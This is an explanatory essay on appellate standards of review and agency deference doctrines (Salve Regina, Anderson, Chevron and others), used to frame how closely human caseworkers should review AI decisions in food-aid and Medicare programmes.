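# Appellate standards of review and deference doctrines as a guide to how far people should second-guess AI decisions

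## What is a standard of review, and how could one apply to an AI?

A standard of review is the rule for how wrong a decision must be before a reviewer may overturn it. Courts of appeal developed such rules for checking trial judges' decisions, and related rules developed for checking those of government agencies. In both settings the reviewer could in principle decide the whole matter again, but usually does not. Lawyers have long argued about when that restraint makes sense, and people who check the output of artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face a similar problem.

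An AI system reads a woman's application for food assistance and her pay slips, and denies the claim because her household earns too much. The denial takes effect only when a caseworker signs it. The caseworker has the file, the AI's stated reason and forty more denials to review. She could ignore the AI's answer and decide the claim from scratch. She could look through the file for an obvious mistake, such as a monthly wage entered as a weekly one, and sign if she finds none. Or she could check only that the AI stayed within the bounds the state had set for it. These options take very different amounts of time, and they would not all result in the same families getting assistance.

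The case is invented, but real systems resemble it. State offices administer the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food-aid programme, and several states have bought AI tools for it. Michigan's tool, MiCARA, checks each case for errors and inconsistencies before the state approves it, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* in Newsweek. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that a state official counted 17,500 such checks in three months. MiCARA flags cases but does not deny them. A pilot in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, is closer to the example. Since January, patients in six states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, and private companies, which the government invited to use AI, handle the requests. Hanson's *AI Companies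 Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that a human clinician must review every denial.

Officials in both programmes stress that a person makes the final decision. A spokesperson for Michigan's health department said that "the eligibility specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision". CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, promises that licensed clinicians will determine every recommendation for non-payment. These assurances establish who is responsible for the decision, but not how sure that person must be before overruling the machine, which a standard of review would specify.

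### Courts, agencies and the questions they decide

A lawsuit or prosecution starts in a trial court, where witnesses testify, lawyers produce documents, and a judge or jury decides what happened and who wins. The loser may then go to an appeals court, which ordinarily hears no witnesses. Its judges read the record (the evidence and reasons that were before the trial court), listen to the lawyers' arguments, and decide whether the trial court made an error serious enough to justify changing the result. If the error is in the factual findings, an American appeals court will usually send the case back for new findings rather than make its own. In France, a first appeal can reopen the facts entirely. A legal system therefore chooses whether its appeals courts should hold back from deciding facts themselves.

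An agency is a part of government that runs a programme under a statute. For example, the Food and Nutrition Service, part of the US Department of Agriculture, oversees SNAP. It writes rules, interprets the statute and approves or refuses what the states propose. Its memo to the states, *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), required them to get approval before using AI in the programme and to explain how they would audit the technology's individual actions when someone appeals. State agencies decide individual claims, which is the other half of an agency's usual work. A person who loses before an agency can often go to court, where judges review the agency's decision under rules similar, but not identical, to those for reviewing trial courts.

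How freely an appeals court may substitute its own answer depends on whether the question is one of fact, law or discretion. Suppose the woman shares a flat with her brother and the AI added his wages to hers. Whether they buy and cook food together is a question of fact, and evidence of how they shop and cook will settle it. Whether the word "household" covers a brother who cooks for himself is a question of law, and the answer should be the same for every claimant who lives that way. Suppose also that her last pay slip arrived two days late and the rules let the office accept or refuse it. Whether to accept it is a question of discretion, which has more than one permissible answer. An appeals court decides the question of law afresh (de novo review), leaves the finding of fact alone unless it is clearly wrong, and leaves the discretionary choice alone if it was permissible. The caseworker's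 options at the start were rough versions of these standards.

In *Then What?*, an article on how American courts should treat agencies, the law professor Lawson (2025) points out that many agency decisions are policy choices that can't be reduced to law or fact, and that courts have never drawn a sharp line between policy and law. An AI's denial can be harder still to classify, because it may be a single word that combines the wage figure, the reading of "household" and the treatment of the late pay slip. Standards of review apply to individual questions, so a caseworker who wanted to use them would first have to identify the separate questions behind the denial.

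### Two ways for a reviewer to go wrong

A reviewer can err by upholding a wrong decision or by overturning a right one. Every standard of review strikes some balance between these errors. A small example with invented figures shows the tradeoff.

Suppose the AI has denied 1,000 claims, 900 of them rightly and 100 wrongly. The caseworker reads every file and forms some degree of doubt about each denial. Her doubts tend to be stronger where the AI was wrong, but some right denials look doubtful to her and some wrong ones look fine. The standard of review sets how much doubt she needs before she may overturn a denial.

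| The caseworker overturns a denial when | Wrong denials she upholds | Right denials she overturns | Mistakes in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| she would have decided otherwise | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| she is firmly convinced that it is a mistake | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| no reasonable official could have made it | 85 | 1 | 86 |

As the standard for overturning a denial rises, the caseworker overturns fewer correct denials but lets more wrong ones stand. When she decides every claim afresh (the top row), 110 mistakes remain, more than the 100 the AI made by itself. She wrongly overturns only one in ten correct denials, but there are 900 of them, so she adds 90 mistakes.

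That result depends on the AI being fairly accurate and on counting all mistakes equally. If 300 of the 1,000 denials were wrong and the caseworker's own error rates stayed the same, deciding afresh would leave 130 mistakes and the firm-conviction standard 157. The two kinds of mistake also do different harm. When she upholds a wrong denial, a family loses its food money, and when she overturns a right one, the state makes a payment it did not owe. Someone who weighed the family's loss at five times the state's would prefer the fresh decision even with the more accurate AI, because the weighted total of mistakes would be 190 rather than 259. Changing the standard cannot reduce both kinds of error at once. To do that, the caseworker has to get better at telling right denials from wrong ones, which takes time, training or a fuller file.

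Michigan's earlier system for detecting unemployment fraud, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years. The state later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and found no fraud in 93 percent of them, Blake reports. More than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy because they could not pay what the system claimed they owed, according to Michigan Public. MiDAS was wrong so often that almost any official who started each case over would have done some good.

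The state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case wrongly, so nobody outside the department can yet say where it falls between those extremes, and choosing a row of the table for it is a guess. The ACLU of Michigan, a civil-liberties group, has asked for evidence that the tool works.

The body that sets the standard may also have more to lose from one kind of error than from the other. Under a recent federal law, most states whose SNAP payment error rate reaches 6 percent will eventually have to pay part of the benefits themselves, and Michigan's rate last year was nearly 10 percent. The rate covers overpayments and underpayments but not eligible people whom the state turned away, as a finance expert pointed out to Blake. A state could therefore lower its rate while denying benefits to a family that qualifies. In the Medicare pilot, the companies' pay depends on requests that did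 not end in a paid claim, although a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. An office with incentives like these has some reason to prefer a standard that lets denials stand.

Reviewing decisions also takes time. If a full re-reading took half an hour (another invented figure), redoing 17,500 cases in three months would occupy seventeen or eighteen people full time. Lawson counts saving time, effort and money among six reasons for deferring to someone else's decision, and accepts that some bad decisions will stand because correcting them would take too much of them. That is in tension with the claim in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) that American civil procedure has almost always put accuracy ahead of efficiency. The two goals do not always conflict, though. In the table above, the caseworker who intervened only when she was firmly convinced made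 fewer mistakes than the one who always trusted her own view.

### What "deference" can mean

Holding back in this way is a form of deference, which means giving a decision some weight because of who made it, beyond the reasons offered for it. Legal usage is looser. Lawson's working definition, drawn from what American federal courts call deference, is giving "some measure of consideration or weight to the decision of another actor". He observes that this ranges from polite respect to "absolute obeisance", and that courts have seldom specified which they meant. At least three meanings need to be distinguished.

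The mildest form of deference is courtesy. The reviewer reads the first decision, takes its reasons seriously and then does what she thinks right. Courts give agencies something close to this, called Skidmore weight after a 1944 Supreme Court case, in which the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades the court. Lawson treats this as the lower bound of deference and partly doubts that it counts as deference, since one could equally say that courts "defer" to private litigants whenever they find them convincing. But a court must at least consider the agency's view, while it has no such duty towards a law professor's article. A caseworker who extended courtesy to the AI would read its explanation before making up her own mind.

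Deference as added weight goes further, because the reviewer gives the decision some weight even when its reasons don't persuade her. Lawson compares this to a thumb on the scale, or a pinkie for weaker versions. A caseworker who leaned slightly towards granting the claim would still sign the denial. She would overturn it only if her disagreement outweighed whatever credit the AI had earned.

Under binding acceptance, the reviewer must accept the answer even if she would have reached a different one. A jury's acquittal in an American criminal case is binding in this way, and no judge may inquire whether that jury was good at finding facts. Chevron deference bound judges in a similar but more limited way. From 1984 to 2024, it required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that the agency administered. Under binding acceptance, the caseworker would sign whatever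 income figure the system produced, as long as the system had authority to calculate it.

When the caseworker and the AI agree, her signature would look the same under any of the three approaches, so the difference shows only when they disagree. An instruction to "defer to the system unless there is a problem" is close to useless because it could describe any of them.

### The AI as first decision-maker

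In the comparison with courts, the AI is the first decision-maker, like a trial judge or an agency, and the human overseer is the reviewer, like an appeals court. The record is the claimant's file and any reasons the AI gives. An office using this comparison would ask, for each part of a decision, what kind of question it involves, whether the AI or the overseer is better placed to answer it, and how convinced the overseer must be that the AI's answer is wrong before changing it.

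Existing arrangements fit this comparison unevenly. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service describes a bot in Georgia that prepares certain SNAP renewals and flags mismatches, after which a state worker reviews and certifies the case. Those roles match well, although the bot follows fixed rules and would not count as AI in the Service's own terms. In Michigan the roles are partly reversed, since the AI checks a case that the office is already handling and the specialist then decides what to do about the flag. Appeals courts also have help that a caseworker lacks, because the losing party has objected and has usually hired a lawyer to point out the mistake. The caseworker in the example gets every denial before the claimant has heard of it, with nobody arguing the claimant's side.

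A reviewer may also be unable to follow the first decision-maker's reasoning. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care for Medicaid patients. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued the state over it, recalls in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that for more than a year and a half, nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked. During that time, the state could not have reviewed the algorithm's decisions by weighing the reasons for them.

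People tend to start the comparison from one of two views. One is that a reviewer should defer to an AI on questions it is better placed than she is to answer, but only as far as that advantage goes. The other is that a human reviewer owes an AI no deference and must decide the matter afresh, because the AI's decision gains no weight from having come first.

Both views have roots in existing law. The competence view is the first of Lawson's six reasons for deferring, that someone else may be better placed to get the right answer. Judge Schlegel expresses the second view in *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, where he asks of trial rulings made with AI help, "why would we ever give deference to a bot?" Some law flatly refuses deference to human institutions too. Florida's constitution forbids state courts to defer to an agency's reading of a statute,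 however expert the agency. Under both views, a caseworker reviewing a decision by a system like MiDAS should start over, but the views would disagree about whether she should defer to an AI that has proved more accurate than she is.

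## How do courts review a trial judge's decision?

American federal appeals courts review a trial judge's decision under three standards, one each for questions of law, fact and discretion. An invented lawsuit with one question of each kind shows how courts apply them.

A firm repaired a baker's oven on Monday 1 March, but the oven still runs cold and she wants her money back. A statute gives customers a refund if they complain "within ten days" of a repair. The baker testifies that she phoned the firm on Friday 12 March. The firm's manager testifies that nobody heard from her until the 22nd. A judge sitting without a jury believes the baker. Her call came eleven calendar days after the repair but only nine working days after it, and the judge reads "ten days" as working days, so he finds that she complained in time. He also refuses to consider an expert's report that blames the way she cleaned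 the oven, because the firm filed it four days after his deadline. The baker wins, and the firm appeals on all three points.

Three appeals judges read the record. They think the trial judge was probably wrong on each point, though they can see how a sensible judge might have ruled as he did. Their doubt is equally strong each time, but they overturn some of his rulings and uphold others.

| The trial judge's ruling | Standard of review | Result on appeal |
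|---|---|---|
| "Ten days" means ten working days | De novo | Overturned |
| The baker phoned on 12 March | Clear error | Stands |
| The expert's report came too late to count | Abuse of discretion | Stands |

Counting calendar days, the baker's complaint came a day late, so she loses her refund. She would have kept it if the appeals judges had owed the trial judge's reading of the statute as much deference as the finding about the date of the call.

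### Questions of law

Under de novo review, the appeals judges' reading of the statute replaces the trial judge's even if his was a reasonable one.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Salve Regina College v. Russell* (1991). Sharon Russell, a nursing student in Rhode Island, signed a contract with her college to lose weight, and the college asked her to withdraw when she missed the targets. She sued for breach of contract. She admitted that she had not fully met the contract's terms, so her claim depended on whether Rhode Island law would accept "substantial performance" (coming close, in good faith) from a student. The state's highest court had so far applied that doctrine only to construction contracts. The federal trial judge predicted that it would extend the doctrine to a case like Russell's. He said that he had been a state trial judge for eighteen and a half years and had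 "a feel" for what the state's supreme court would do. A jury then awarded Russell about $30,500, and the appeals court upheld the award, citing its customary deference to local judges on local law.

The Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that the appeals court had to decide the question of state law for itself. The majority based this more on judges' working conditions than on their ability. A trial judge rules alone, often in the middle of a trial, while concentrating mostly on witnesses and evidence. Appeals judges have a settled record and better-researched legal arguments, and they sit in panels where they can debate one another. They should still read the trial judge's reasoning carefully, and if he knows the local law well, his opinion will show it. But they may not rely on his "inarticulable intuitions", and the majority expected this rule to encourage trial judges to explain their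 reasoning.

Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, thought the deference sensible because predicting what a state's judges will do takes experience of those judges as well as legal skill, and this trial judge had that experience. The majority replied that lawyers can explain the sources of state law to an appeals judge as well as to a local one. That reply is convincing for anything a lawyer can put into a brief, but weaker for the kind of hunch that has often proved right but that the judge can't explain. Under *Salve Regina*, an appeals court must disregard such a hunch, however good the judge's record.

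The majority conceded that the choice of standard would change few results. Often the state's courts have already settled the point, the two federal courts agree, or the trial judge was so plainly wrong that his ruling would be reversed under any standard. The standard matters when the appeals court would have decided differently but can't call the first decision clear error, as with the baker's "ten days." The Supreme Court cited a real example, *In re McLinn* (1984), in which a panel of appeals judges indicated that they would affirm under the clear-error standard and reverse under de novo review.

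### Findings of fact

The appeals judges also doubt that the baker phoned on 12 March, but they cannot overturn a finding just because they think it is probably wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the test in *United States v. U.S. Gypsum* (1948). A finding is clearly erroneous when the reviewing court, after looking at all the evidence, "is left with the definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed". This can be true even when some evidence supports the finding. In *Gypsum*, the government had accused makers of gypsum board of fixing prices through patent licences, and the trial court found no conspiracy. The Supreme Court reversed that finding as clearly erroneous. It gave little weight to witnesses who denied acting together, because documents from the time contradicted them.

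Courts don't attach a percentage to "firm conviction". In *Parts and Electric Motors v. Sterling Electric* (1988), a federal appeals court in Chicago said that a clearly erroneous decision must strike the judges as wrong with the force of a "five-week-old, unrefrigerated dead fish", though other judges have described the standard more mildly.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985) is the fullest account of what the test rules out. Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher, was the only woman among eight applicants to run a city's recreation programme. Four men on the selection committee voted for a 24-year-old man with a new degree in physical education, and the one woman voted for Anderson. After a two-day trial, the judge found that the committee had rejected Anderson because of her sex. He found that she was better qualified, that the male members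 were biased, and that the committee had seriously asked only her how her spouse felt about the job. The appeals court went through the record, disagreed with all three findings and reversed.

The committee's chairwoman had made a remark to the successful candidate about how his new bride would react. On paper this looks like the question Anderson was asked. The trial judge, who had heard the chairwoman testify, took it as a facetious remark made out of annoyance at how Anderson was treated. The Supreme Court held that the appeals court should have deferred to his interpretation of what he heard, and it restored his decision. An appeals court may not reverse a plausible finding even if its judges are convinced they would have weighed the evidence differently. The Court repeated a rule from an antitrust case, *United States v. Yellow Cab* (1949), that choosing between two views the evidence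 permits can't be clear error.

In principle, then, two courts could reach opposite findings on the same facts, and both findings could be upheld on review. Something close to this happened in *Cooper v. Harris* (2017), a U.S. Supreme Court case about voting districts in North Carolina. A state court had rejected the claim that race drove the design of one district, but a federal trial court accepted it. The justices said that even if the state court's view of the evidence was permissible, the federal court's might be too, and that they were reviewing only the federal finding.

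*Anderson* also held that the clear-error test applies to findings based on documents or on inferences from other facts. Several appeals courts had claimed the right to decide questions afresh when the evidence was all on paper, since they could read a letter as well as any trial judge. The Supreme Court rejected that theory, and it required still greater deference where a finding depends on which witness to believe. Later that year an amendment added the point about documents to Rule 52(a), the federal rule that contains the clear-error standard. The Court also said that a judge's findings remain his own even if he copies them word for word from a draft by the winning side's lawyers, although it had criticised judges for doing this. Courts reviewing findings that an AI drafted for a judge will have to consider that passage.

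In the baker's case, the judge heard two people contradict each other and believed one of them, and nothing in the record makes his choice implausible. But suppose unchallenged phone company records showed no call to the firm from any phone she could have used until 22 March. Her testimony would still be some evidence for the earlier date, but the appeals judges could be firmly convinced that the judge had made a mistake and overturn the finding.

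### Discretionary choices

The judge was free to accept or refuse the late expert report, as with the claimant's late pay slip. The appeals judges would have accepted it because the four-day delay did little harm, but the trial judge had set a deadline and the firm had missed it, so his refusal was within the permitted range.

A court reviewing for abuse of discretion examines how the trial judge reached a decision as well as the decision itself. The U.S. Supreme Court explained this in *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx* (1990). A law firm had accused a clothing maker of a nationwide price-fixing conspiracy after research that consisted of telephone calls to salespeople in menswear shops in four eastern cities. The trial judge found this research grossly inadequate and made the firm pay $21,452.52 under a rule against baseless lawsuits. The firm argued that the appeals court should have reviewed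 the facts for clear error, whether the firm had broken the rule de novo, and the size of the penalty for abuse of discretion. The Court chose a single abuse-of-discretion standard for the whole ruling. It added that a trial judge necessarily abuses his discretion if he relies on a mistaken view of the law or a clearly erroneous view of the evidence.

This test therefore includes the other two. Suppose the baker's judge had refused the report because he wrongly believed that the rules forbade him to accept anything late. His order would have been the same, but the appeals court could reverse it for that legal mistake without deciding whether four days was too long. The court defers to his weighing of the considerations only if he has the law right and has made no clear mistake about the facts.

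The latitude a trial judge gets under the "abuse of discretion" standard varies from ruling to ruling. Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge in New York, complained in "Indiscretion about Discretion" (1982) that courts used the phrase for very different tests. Under the most deferential, an appeals court would step in only if the trial judge's decision was close to irrational, while under the least deferential it would correct almost any ordinary mistake. Friendly wanted the amount of deference to depend on the reason for giving it. He thought trial judges should have wide latitude on rulings that depend on having watched the trial, but that appeals courts should develop rules for considerations that recur from case to case, so that similar litigants get similar treatment.

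The law professor Maurice Rosenberg had earlier distinguished two things judges call discretion, in "Judicial Discretion of the Trial Court, Viewed from Above" (1971). Sometimes no rule dictates an answer, and the judge is free to choose. At other times there is a right answer, or at least a better one, but appeals courts will let a wrong one stand. Rosenberg called this a right to be wrong without incurring reversal. An office that gives an AI "discretion" over late documents could mean either. A reviewer who disagrees with the AI must let its decision stand in both cases, but she has found an error only in the second.

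### Choosing the standard

Sometimes a statute or rule sets the standard of review, as Rule 52(a) does for findings of fact. Otherwise, judges look at how appeals courts have traditionally handled that kind of ruling. Cases are harder when neither source helps, or when the parties dispute whether a question is one of law or fact.

In *Miller v. Fenton* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court admitted that it had found no rule that reliably separates a factual finding from a legal conclusion. It said that calling an issue "law" or "fact" is sometimes "as much a matter of allocation as it is of analysis". When an issue is not clearly one or the other, the label has at times depended on which court is "better positioned" to decide it. Judges may therefore first decide who should have the last word and then choose the label to match. A caseworker could not determine how far to trust an AI's conclusion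 just by checking whether it was factual, because that classification already includes a judgement about who is better at answering the question.

*Pierce v. Underwood* (1988) applied this idea. A party who wins a case against the federal government can recover lawyers' fees unless the government's position was "substantially justified". That is partly a legal question, since it depends on how strong the government's legal arguments were, but the Supreme Court chose abuse-of-discretion review. As the Court recounted in *Cooter & Gell*, the trial judge was better placed to assess the facts on which justification depended. If appeals judges reviewed the legal part afresh, they would also have to decide what the government could reasonably have believed the law was at an earlier date, and the answer would clarify nothing for anyone else. Finally, the facts in such disputes were too varied to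 produce a general rule. *Pierce* quoted Rosenberg's description of them as "multifarious, fleeting, special, narrow facts that utterly resist generalization".

*McLane v. EEOC* (2017) followed the same method. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that investigates discrimination at work, was looking into a strength test that a grocery distributor gave its workers, and it demanded the names and contact details of people who had taken the test. A trial judge refused to enforce the demand, and an appeals court decided the issue afresh and reversed him. The Supreme Court held that the appeals court should have used the abuse-of-discretion standard, both because most appeals courts had long done so and because whether a demand is relevant or too burdensome depends heavily on the circumstances of the investigation. Justice Ginsburg agreed about the standard but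 would have left the appeals court's decision in place, because she thought the trial judge had misunderstood the legal meaning of "relevant". When the case went back, the appeals court ruled against the trial judge again, this time for abusing his discretion.

Many disputes involve what lawyers call a mixed question, where the facts and the legal test are settled but the parties disagree about whether the facts meet the test. Suppose nobody disputes that on 12 March the baker told the firm's receptionist that "the oven is running cold again". The mixed question is whether she made a complaint as the statute defines it.

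*U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018) is the main authority on such questions. A bankrupt company needed the consent of a creditor who was not an "insider", meaning someone too close to the company for his vote to count. The company's owner held a claim against it worth $2.76 million on paper. A member of the owner's board offered that claim to her romantic partner, a retired surgeon, who bought it for $5,000. The bankruptcy judge decided that the surgeon was not an insider, because he had bought the claim as a speculative investment and the couple lived apart and kept their finances separate. The remaining question was whether, on those facts, the two had dealt with each other as strangers would.

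Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, said that the standard of review for a mixed question depends on whether answering it involves mainly legal or factual work. If the appeals court would have to develop the legal test in a way that guides later cases, it should decide de novo. If it would have to immerse itself in the details of one relationship or transaction, it should usually defer. The question about the sale to the surgeon depended on such details, so the bankruptcy judge's answer stood unless it was clearly wrong. In the baker's case, whether a spoken complaint can ever satisfy the statute is mostly a legal question, since the answer would govern every customer who telephones instead of writing. Whether these few words to this receptionist amounted to a complaint is mostly a factual one. The food-assistance example presents the same difficulty if the claimant's brother eats with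 her on some evenings and cooks for himself on others.

Courts can also split a mixed question into parts before applying *Lakeridge*. In the patent case *Teva v. Sandoz* (2015), the Supreme Court told appeals courts to review the underlying facts for clear error and the final legal reading de novo.

### The courts' reasons, and where they conflict

The first reason courts usually give for deferring to a trial judge is that he is closer to the evidence. He sees a witness hesitate, and he may have dealt with the same lawyers for months. In *Anderson v City of Bessemer City, North Carolina*, the Supreme Court added that finding facts is a trial judge's main job, and that "with experience in fulfilling that role comes expertise". Repeating his work on appeal would "very likely" add only negligibly to accuracy, it said, and would take up a great deal of judges' time. The Court also cared about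 finality, and thought it too much to make parties who had already put their effort into persuading one judge persuade three more. Predictable deference also discourages weak appeals, as the Court noted in *Cooter & Gell*.

The need for uniform rules is mostly a reason to let the appeals court decide what a rule means. If each trial judge in a region could interpret "ten days" differently, a customer's rights would depend on which judge heard her case. An appeals court can prevent this because its interpretation binds all the trial judges in the region.

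These reasons don't always recommend the same standard. When the evidence is entirely on paper, closeness to it gives the trial judge no advantage. The appeals courts that used to decide such cases afresh were therefore following the idea of relative institutional competence (who is better placed to answer) quite faithfully. The Supreme Court overruled them, citing experience, finality and the resources a second review would use. Much of its reasoning depends on the claim that a second reading would add little accuracy, and the words "very likely" show that this was the justices' estimate. Measurement might show that the accuracy of second readings varies a good deal with the kind of document.

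Saving time and ending lawsuits sooner also can't, on their own, explain why appellate courts defer to trial judges on facts but not on law, since deciding either kind of question twice takes time and prolongs the lawsuit. The difference is how many people the second answer helps. When an appellate court decides what "ten days" means, it settles the matter for every future customer in the region, whereas deciding again when the baker made her phone call would settle it only for her.

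In *Salve Regina*, the majority gave no independent weight to the trial judge's years on the bench when reviewing his decision on a question of law, partly because deferring to each local judge would let a state's law develop differently in different federal courtrooms. That experience would have counted in his favour on a question of fact.

Deference can also change how the trial judge behaves. A judge who wants the baker to win, and who expects the appeals court to count calendar days, could find that she phoned on Wednesday the 10th. His ruling would then be harder to overturn, because it would rest on a finding of fact instead of a reading of the law. In Shahshahani's formal model, trial courts use findings of fact to reach the outcomes they prefer, and appeals courts anticipate this when they write legal rules. Trial courts in the model do not always report the facts truthfully, and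 the distortion does not simply grow as the two courts' preferences move apart. The model shows that judges would have a motive to distort the facts, but it would take evidence from actual cases to show how often they do.

A deferential standard may also lead reviewers to read less of the record. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City*, Justice Powell agreed that the appeals court had gone too far, but he wrote separately because he worried that busy judges would think it had been wrong to review the whole record carefully, and would start approving findings in a single sentence. Under the clear-error standard, a reviewer may overturn a finding only if she is firmly convinced it is mistaken, which she can't be if she hasn't read the record. The standard saves her time only if she reads less, and then she is less likely to notice the mistakes she is still supposed to correct.

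Deference may not reward good explanations either. De novo review gives a trial judge a reason to explain himself, since only his reasoning can influence the appeals court. His findings of fact get deference even when he explains them badly. In *Amadeo v. Zant* (1988), a trial court was imprecise in explaining its findings, and an appeals court drew its own conclusions from the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court because the trial judge could reasonably have disbelieved the lawyers whose statements were at issue, and his vagueness did not excuse the appeals court for finding facts itself.

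### Close review despite the trial judge's advantage

Appeals courts review some questions closely even though the trial judge is better placed to answer them. In *Lakeridge*, the Court noted that it approaches mixed questions differently when the Constitution is involved, and two decisions show why.

*Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984) began with a magazine's review of a loudspeaker, in which the reviewer wrote that the sound of individual instruments "tended to wander about the room". The manufacturer sued, saying that the sound moved only along the wall between the speakers. Under American law, such a plaintiff can win damages for a false statement only by proving, with convincing clarity, that the writer knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The engineer who had helped write the review testified that by "about the room" he had meant along the wall. The judge did not believe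 him, concluded that he must have known the sentence was false, and found for the manufacturer.

The Supreme Court held that appeals judges must decide for themselves whether the evidence meets the constitutional test, although under *Anderson* this would seem an easy case for deference. What a person knew when he wrote a sentence is a fact about his state of mind, like the committee's motive for rejecting Anderson, and the trial judge had watched the engineer testify. The Court accepted the finding that the engineer was not believable on the stand. But disbelieving his later explanation of his words does not prove that he knew they were false when he chose them, so the manufacturer lost. Justice Rehnquist dissented, arguing that knowledge is a plain question of fact and that the trial judge was the right person to answer it.

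The disagreement was about the harm a mistake could do as well as who sees the evidence better. If a trial judge wrongly finds that a writer lied, the damages may deter other writers from publishing things that are true. In *Miller* the Supreme Court gave another reason for close review. Some legal principles take on meaning only as courts apply them to particular facts, so an appeals court that always deferred on the application could not do its main job of explaining what the law is. The Court also noted that, on rare occasions, it had reviewed closely to make up for bias or some other failing in whoever found the facts. Doubt about a fact-finder's impartiality is a reason for closer review even if the fact-finder is skilled.

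*Miller* concerned a murder suspect who confessed after 58 minutes of questioning. A detective had told him falsely that the victim had just died, and had assured him that whoever did it needed medical help and not punishment. After confessing, the suspect fell into what the detective called a state of shock. New Jersey's highest court held that he had confessed voluntarily. A federal statute told federal courts to presume that state courts' findings of fact were correct, so the case depended on whether voluntariness was a question of fact. The Supreme Court held that it was a legal question for independent review. Fifty years of precedent supported this, and the question covered whether a fair system can tolerate the methods the police used, in addition to the suspect's state of mind. The trial judge also had less of his usual advantage, because the important events had taken place in an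 interrogation room and not in front of him. Federal courts still had to defer to the state courts on what the detective had said and done, which remained a question of fact.

*Ornelas v. United States* (1996) extended independent review to police searches without a warrant. Officers in Milwaukee became suspicious of two men whose car, with California plates, was parked outside a motel in December. They found the men's names in a drug-intelligence database, searched the car and discovered cocaine behind a loose door panel. A trial judge who knows the city and hears the officers testify has advantages in deciding whether they had sufficient grounds before they opened the panel. But the Court reasoned that if appeals courts deferred to trial judges, two judges could reach opposite conclusions on nearly identical facts and both rulings would stand, and the police would not know in advance what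 they may do. The justices therefore required de novo review of whether the grounds were sufficient and clear-error review of what the officers saw and did.

Rehnquist had defended local experience in *Salve Regina*, and in his *Ornelas* opinion he wrote that appeals courts should give "due weight" to the inferences that local judges and police officers draw from the facts. A loose panel that means little to most people, for example, may suggest hidden drugs to an officer who has searched many cars for them. Justice Scalia, the only dissenter, objected that the opinion contradicted itself, because de novo review gives no weight to the trial judge's conclusion. He also doubted that close review would bring much uniformity, because the facts of searches differ too much for one decision to guide the next. He had made roughly the same argument in his opinion for the Court in *Pierce*.

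Under *Ornelas*, courts still defer to a magistrate who found, before a search, that police had sufficient grounds for a warrant. A trial judge who decides the same question after a warrantless search gets no such deference, even though the judge has heard both sides and the magistrate heard only the police. The Court reasoned that this difference encourages police to get warrants, because a search with a warrant is harder to challenge afterwards.

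## How did courts defer to government agencies, and what replaced that?

Appeals courts decide questions of law afresh when they review a trial judge's ruling. But during the forty years of *Chevron* deference, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that it administered.

Congress often writes statutes in broad terms, so agencies constantly have to interpret them. A statute may direct an agency to act against an "unreasonable risk" to health without specifying how much risk is unreasonable. Somebody must decide that before a factory owner can know what the law requires. The agency has chemists and years of experience with similar factories, while the court has legal training and is independent of the officials who want to regulate her. The Supreme Court has changed its position more than once on whose interpretation should prevail.

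### Advice that does not bind

In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), seven workers at a meat-packing plant in Texas sued for overtime pay. Several nights a week, they stayed at or near the plant after their shift in case a fire alarm went off. Alarms were rare, and the men spent most of those hours sleeping or amusing themselves. The lower courts held that this waiting could not count as work. The federal official who administered the wage law thought that all of it should count except the time for sleeping and eating.

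Congress had given this official no power to decide the dispute, so his view could not bind a court. But he had dealt with waiting time in many workplaces, and the Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider his view when they took up the case again. The Court said the weight of such a view depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is, whether the view has been consistent over time, and whatever else gives it "power to persuade, if lacking power to control".

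These factors are all signs that the agency is probably right. An agency that has held the same view for twenty years, for instance, is unlikely to have invented it to win one lawsuit.

Two years later Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which still governs most court challenges to federal agencies. It requires courts to review some agency decisions leniently. They may set aside a policy choice if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and findings of fact from a formal hearing if they lack "substantial evidence". The Act also requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions" of law, and does not mention deference on those questions. In 2024 the justices disagreed over whether that silence ruled out deference.

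### Chevron's two steps

The Clean Air Act required companies in polluted areas to get a permit before they built or modified a "stationary source" of air pollution. It was unclear whether a source meant one piece of equipment or a whole plant. Suppose a factory installs a boiler that emits 80 tonnes of pollution a year and shuts down an old one that emitted 90. The new boiler needs a permit if each boiler is a source, but not if the whole factory is the source, because the factory's emissions have fallen by 10 tonnes. In 1981 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had changed its position before, let states treat a plant as if it sat under a single bubble, so that only its total emissions counted. An environmental group sued and won in the appeals court.

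The Supreme Court reversed in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), using a two-step test. At step one, judges use the ordinary tools of interpretation, such as a statute's wording, structure and history, to determine whether Congress addressed the precise question. If it did, they enforce its answer, even if the agency disagrees. The Court found that Congress had not specifically addressed whether to count each boiler or the whole plant. At step two, judges ask only whether the agency's reading is permissible. Counting the whole plant was a permissible way to reconcile cleaner air with economic growth, so the EPA won.

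The Court held that the EPA's changes of position did not reduce the deference courts owed it. Under *Skidmore*, an agency's reading is less persuasive if the agency has changed its mind, but under *Chevron* each new reading bound the courts as firmly as the last. A later president's EPA could have gone back to counting individual boilers and won again. In *Brand X* (2005), the Court even let agencies depart from a court's earlier reading of a statute, unless that court had held the statute unambiguous.

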